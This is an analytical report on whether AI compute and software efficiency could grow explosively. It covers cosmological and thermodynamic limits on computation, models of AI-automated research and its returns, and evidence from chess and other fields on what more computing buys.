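The expansion of the universe limits the total amount of computation as well as how fast capacity can grow. Krauss and Starkman estimated in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that no civilisation could ever process more than about 1.35 × 10^120 bits of information.

The universe's expansion is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, are receding too fast for anything we send to reach them. A civilisation that wants to bring energy home can only go half as far, because the energy has to travel back. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches the returning radiation, which loses seven eighths of its energy on average. This leaves 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon. Krauss and Starkman's refined calculation gives 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

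They then divide this energy by Landauer's minimum at the lowest temperature a computer could reach without using energy for cooling. That temperature is about 3 × 10^−30 K, not zero, because the horizon in an accelerating universe gives off faint radiation.

A civilisation could instead leave its computers near distant galaxies and have them send back only their results. Krauss and Starkman calculate that the civilisation could then process about a sixth as much information, because the expansion of the universe eventually cuts the distant computers off. The limit would be much stricter if the acceleration of the expansion increased over time.

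"Universal Limits on Computation" concludes that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years, because the universe's accelerating expansion limits the total information that can ever be processed. The schedules in this report double faster than Moore's law. If each FLOP processes 20 bits, yearly doubling would reach that limit in about 296 years, monthly doubling in 25 years and daily doubling in 304 days.

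These times are still far too long. The budget depends on waiting until the universe is almost perfectly cold, but a civilisation whose computing doubled every year would do nearly all its computing long before then. At the present temperature of space, about 2.7 K, the same energy would process 10^30 times less information, which removes about 100 doublings. Light could also reach only a tiny part of our galaxy within 296 years.

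### How soon growth would have to slow

Capacity wouldn't necessarily grow at full speed until it hit a ceiling. Ord gives the standard equation for growth that levels off, which for capacity C and ceiling K is

dC/dt = kC − kC²/K

The second term is negligible at first. The growth rate has fallen by an eighth when capacity is three doublings below the ceiling, and by half when it is one doubling below. Growth of this kind would start to slow noticeably about three doublings before the levels in the table.

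On Earth, growth would therefore have to slow after at most about 45 doublings, unless reversible computing proved practical on a huge scale. Yearly doubling could continue until around 2070, monthly doubling for just under four years, and daily doubling for about six weeks. With CMOS chips, and waste heat held to 1% of absorbed sunlight, growth would have to slow after about 21 doublings, or less than two years of monthly doubling.

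Either limit leaves room for the ten doublings of an effective explosion. The best possible CMOS chips would supply 7.7 doublings without extra power. The other 2.3 would require about five times as much electricity as AI chips use now.

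## Whether better software could supply the explosion, and what more computation buys

Better software could let computers do more work without new chips or extra electricity. If a new program gets the same result with half as many operations, the same chips can do twice as much work. Effective compute, which is capacity multiplied by software efficiency, could therefore rise a thousandfold while capacity stayed the same.

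Hardware and software have recently improved at similar speeds. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and a mid-range estimate is that AI software triples in efficiency each year. If both rates held, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, doubling in just under four months. It would take a little over three years to rise a thousandfold, whereas an explosion in effective compute would produce that rise in one year.

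### Why the fastest loop may be in software

A feedback loop that improves only software isn't delayed by the time it takes to build factories. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

Eth and Davidson expect research to speed up soon after it is automated. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained one in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expect this number to reach many millions within a few years. The first models able to do the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But more efficient software would soon reduce the amount of thinking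 required. Their rough guess is that software efficiency would go from doubling every six months to doubling every month or two.

Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling continues to need 50% more papers than the last, it takes three quarters as long, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4½ months, and growth keeps slowing.

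Eth and Davidson summarise this with the return to research, the number of times software doubles when all the research effort so far doubles. Call it ρ. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/ρ) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers work on it. The doubling time therefore changes each time by a factor of

2^(1/ρ − 1)

Doubling times shrink if ρ is above 1 and lengthen if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With ρ = 3, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days, and software efficiency becomes infinite in less than 12 weeks. With ρ = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software efficiency still improves about 30-fold in ten months.

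Effective compute could rise explosively even if its growth never accelerated. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold rise within a year needs a return (ρ) of only about 0.95. If it takes two months, ρ must be about 1.2. If it takes six months, even an unlimited return would only just produce a thousandfold rise in that time. The initial jump in research speed therefore matters as much as the return.

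### How large the return to research is

Eth and Davidson start with estimates by Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For computer vision, the central estimate of ρ is 1.4, and the true value is probably between 0.8 and 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson get about 4, because efficiency grew 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7%. They advise particular caution about that figure.

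They then raise the estimates, because the data leave out improvements made after a model's main training and abilities that earlier models lacked. They think each omission could double ρ, so their best guess is 1 to 4. For a world with fixed hardware, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2. The answer depends largely on these adjustments, which are judgments, since the final range includes both fizzles and explosions.

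The same measure is about 5 to 7 for computer hardware, according to Davidson's earlier work, so software doesn't have better returns than chips. Software's advantage is that improving it doesn't require manufacturing anything.

Counting only researchers also overstates the return, because their computing capacity grew at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of all research inputs, each weighted by its share of spending. In the data they collect, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and AI chip capacity grew 3.3-fold, while salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year, total research inputs grew about threefold.

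The estimates of efficiency growth vary much more. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put it as low as 1.5-fold a year for small models, while Anson Ho (2026) puts it at tenfold a year when counting every stage of development. The table shows the return that each estimate in the collection implies, assuming research inputs tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time | Implied ρ |
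|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5 times | 21 months | 0.4 |
| Main training run, leading models | 2.5 times | 9 months | 0.8 |
| Main training run, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 8 months | 1.0 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 7 months | 1.1 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 3.6 months | 2.1 |

The published estimates thus fall on both sides of the threshold. Estimating is difficult partly because outsiders have only uncertain figures for the computing used to train models since 2024.

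AI companies' own measurements vary just as widely. OpenAI reported that the computing needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For game-playing programs, over shorter periods, it reported doublings every four months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. These results show that efficiency can rise very fast on one task without rising as fast in general.

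Estimates based on prices are even higher. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But prices also fall when chips improve or sellers accept lower profits, so these declines overstate progress in software.

### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity was also quadrupling each year, so past gains in software are weak evidence of what researchers could discover without new chips.

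Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, every researcher could run experiments on that scale. This reply works well for experiments of a fixed size. But if discoveries require experiments as large as the newest models, and developers use each gain in efficiency to make those models larger, the same chips can run no more experiments than before.

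Researchers may be able to learn from smaller experiments. OpenAI reported that it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is probably easier than finding a new method that works at that scale. AI researchers could also check experiments for mistakes before running them, stop them as soon as the result was clear, or work on prompts and other tools that need little computing.

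Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at a small one. This gap supports the more pessimistic view, because it suggests that part of the gain may depend on building ever larger models. Eth and Davidson raise this possibility themselves. Each increase in scale may have given researchers new easy discoveries, which would run out if hardware stayed fixed.

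AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for their experiments. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* says a shortage is likely soon for AI agents that work through long tasks, the kind of AI that automated research would use.

### Shorter training runs

Training a leading model takes months, but Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to finish sooner. If software became 30 times as efficient, they could train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective compute. If every run were shorter than the last, training time could approach zero.

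Even if training time stops falling at some minimum, as Ord expects, an effective explosion would be possible, because each new model could be much more than twice as efficient as the one before. With three-month runs, four generations of models would fit into a year, and each would have to be 5.6 times as efficient as the last to produce a thousandfold rise within that year. Each run would therefore have to bring a gain that takes about 19 months at today's pace of threefold improvement a year. With one-month runs, each generation would need to be only 1.8 times as efficient as the last.

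Ord also points out that research could become dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and research then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the present rate. Software efficiency now triples each year, so a decade of progress would make software about 59,000 times as efficient, if that much improvement is possible.

### Whether the loop is accelerating already

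In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculated that for progress to keep accelerating under those conditions, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

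Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of only about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15% a point. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, but it has been getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

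They describe the calculation as rough, and it depends on information that AI companies mostly keep private. No public data show how much computing the companies use to run AI for their own research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling about every month. That fits a strengthening loop, but spending measures how much AI the researchers use rather than how much they discover.

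Fast progress alone wouldn't settle the question either. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), making researchers more productive speeds up progress without strengthening the self-improvement loop. The loop can also become strong enough to accelerate before progress visibly speeds up, and it can weaken again as research gets harder. Several companies that share their improvements can accelerate together even if none could alone.

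An acceleration might also stop early because AI improves some parts of the software much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues call such short accelerations growth spurts. If training has two steps that each take half the computing, making one of them a thousand times as efficient cuts the total by only about half. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's speed can at most double its efficiency.

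The capacity to run AI agents also grew 4.6-fold over the past year, while peak operations grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's figures. The difference came largely from newer chips with better memory, which factories still had to make, so it is poor evidence of a software explosion.

### Faster minds and better minds

A large rise in effective compute could have very different results depending on how people or machines used it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which minds run faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which they become better at solving problems. He imagines a society of minds living inside computers. If the computers speed up the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. To outsiders, the society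 thinks faster and faster, until the two sides can no longer hold a conversation.

Suppose capacity doubles every month and the society uses all the extra computing for speed. After a year, its members live through about 11 years for each day that passes outside. To them, a laboratory experiment that takes a week outside seems to last about 78 years. A speed explosion therefore helps most with problems that thinking alone can solve.

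### What ten times as much computing has bought

Thorstad's evidence that exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). The table gives the paper's results for five fields, and its last column extends them to the thousandfold rise of an effective explosion.

| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing | Gain from 1,000 times, at the same rate |
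|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 726 rating points |
| Go | 246 rating points | 738 rating points |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 20 points out of 100 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | a third of a degree | one degree |
| Finding oil (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | impossible |

Chess shows why the amount of computing needed rises so quickly. If a player always has ten possible moves, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Each extra move takes ten times as much computing. Real programs ignore many of the moves, but the number of positions still grows exponentially.

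In such fields, doubling computing on a fixed schedule produces steady improvement. A chess program gains about 73 rating points with each doubling, so it would improve by about 73 points a year if computing doubled yearly, or 73 points a month if it doubled monthly. This pattern can't always continue. In the oil figures, three tenfold increases in computing would add 129 percentage points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%.

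Thompson and colleagues attribute between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields to computing power, including 88% in chess. The chess figure probably gives software too little credit. Programs and computers improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues cite a study concluding that a modern chess program would have reached the level of world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him a few years later.

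### Why chess progress is both linear and exponential

In the second post of his series for Princeton CITP, Felten used chess to question the intelligence explosion. The ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while both computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had grown exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, he argued, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence produces only linear growth in its ability to design the next one. Intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly, roughly as T log T, where T is time. He thought such diminishing returns were very plausible but didn't claim to know that machine design has them.

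Ord replies that the straight line comes from the choice of measure. A chess rating, or Elo score, is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other:

strength = 10^(rating/400)

A lead of 100 points therefore means odds of about 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. Measured by the odds of winning, that is exponential growth of about 24% a year. Ord concludes that it is reasonable to describe progress in chess as either linear or exponential.

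For the research loop, however, the two measures lead to opposite conclusions. Each doubling of computing has raised chess strength by about 52%. If it raised research speed by as much, the gain would be far above the 14% that chip research needs for doubling times to shrink. If research speed rose like the chess rating, the percentage gain would eventually fall below 14%. Chess results can't show which pattern research follows. It would be better to measure directly how much sooner AI researchers finish the next improvement when they have twice as much computing.

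The choice between strength and rating doesn't affect whether growth becomes infinite, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without limit also rises without limit. But rating rises much more slowly along the way. If a chess program ran on computers that followed the four-year hyperbola, its rating would become infinite at t*, but one day before then it would have risen by only about 770 points.

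Other measures differ in more important ways, because an AI system can improve without limit at some tasks and stop improving at others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding, parts of mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. This could strengthen the research loop without doing much for the rest of the economy. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI may stop improving at tasks that lack such a check.

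Felten saw a similar gap between computing and human welfare. He estimated that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades, or some 33 doublings, without fundamentally changing human life. Each doubling could help doctors find new drugs or compare treatments, but health improved far more slowly than computers did. His examples come from a period when people did the research and used computers as tools, so they are weaker evidence about a future in which AI does the research. But even in that future, new drugs would have to be tested in patients, and faster computers would not make patients' bodies respond any faster.
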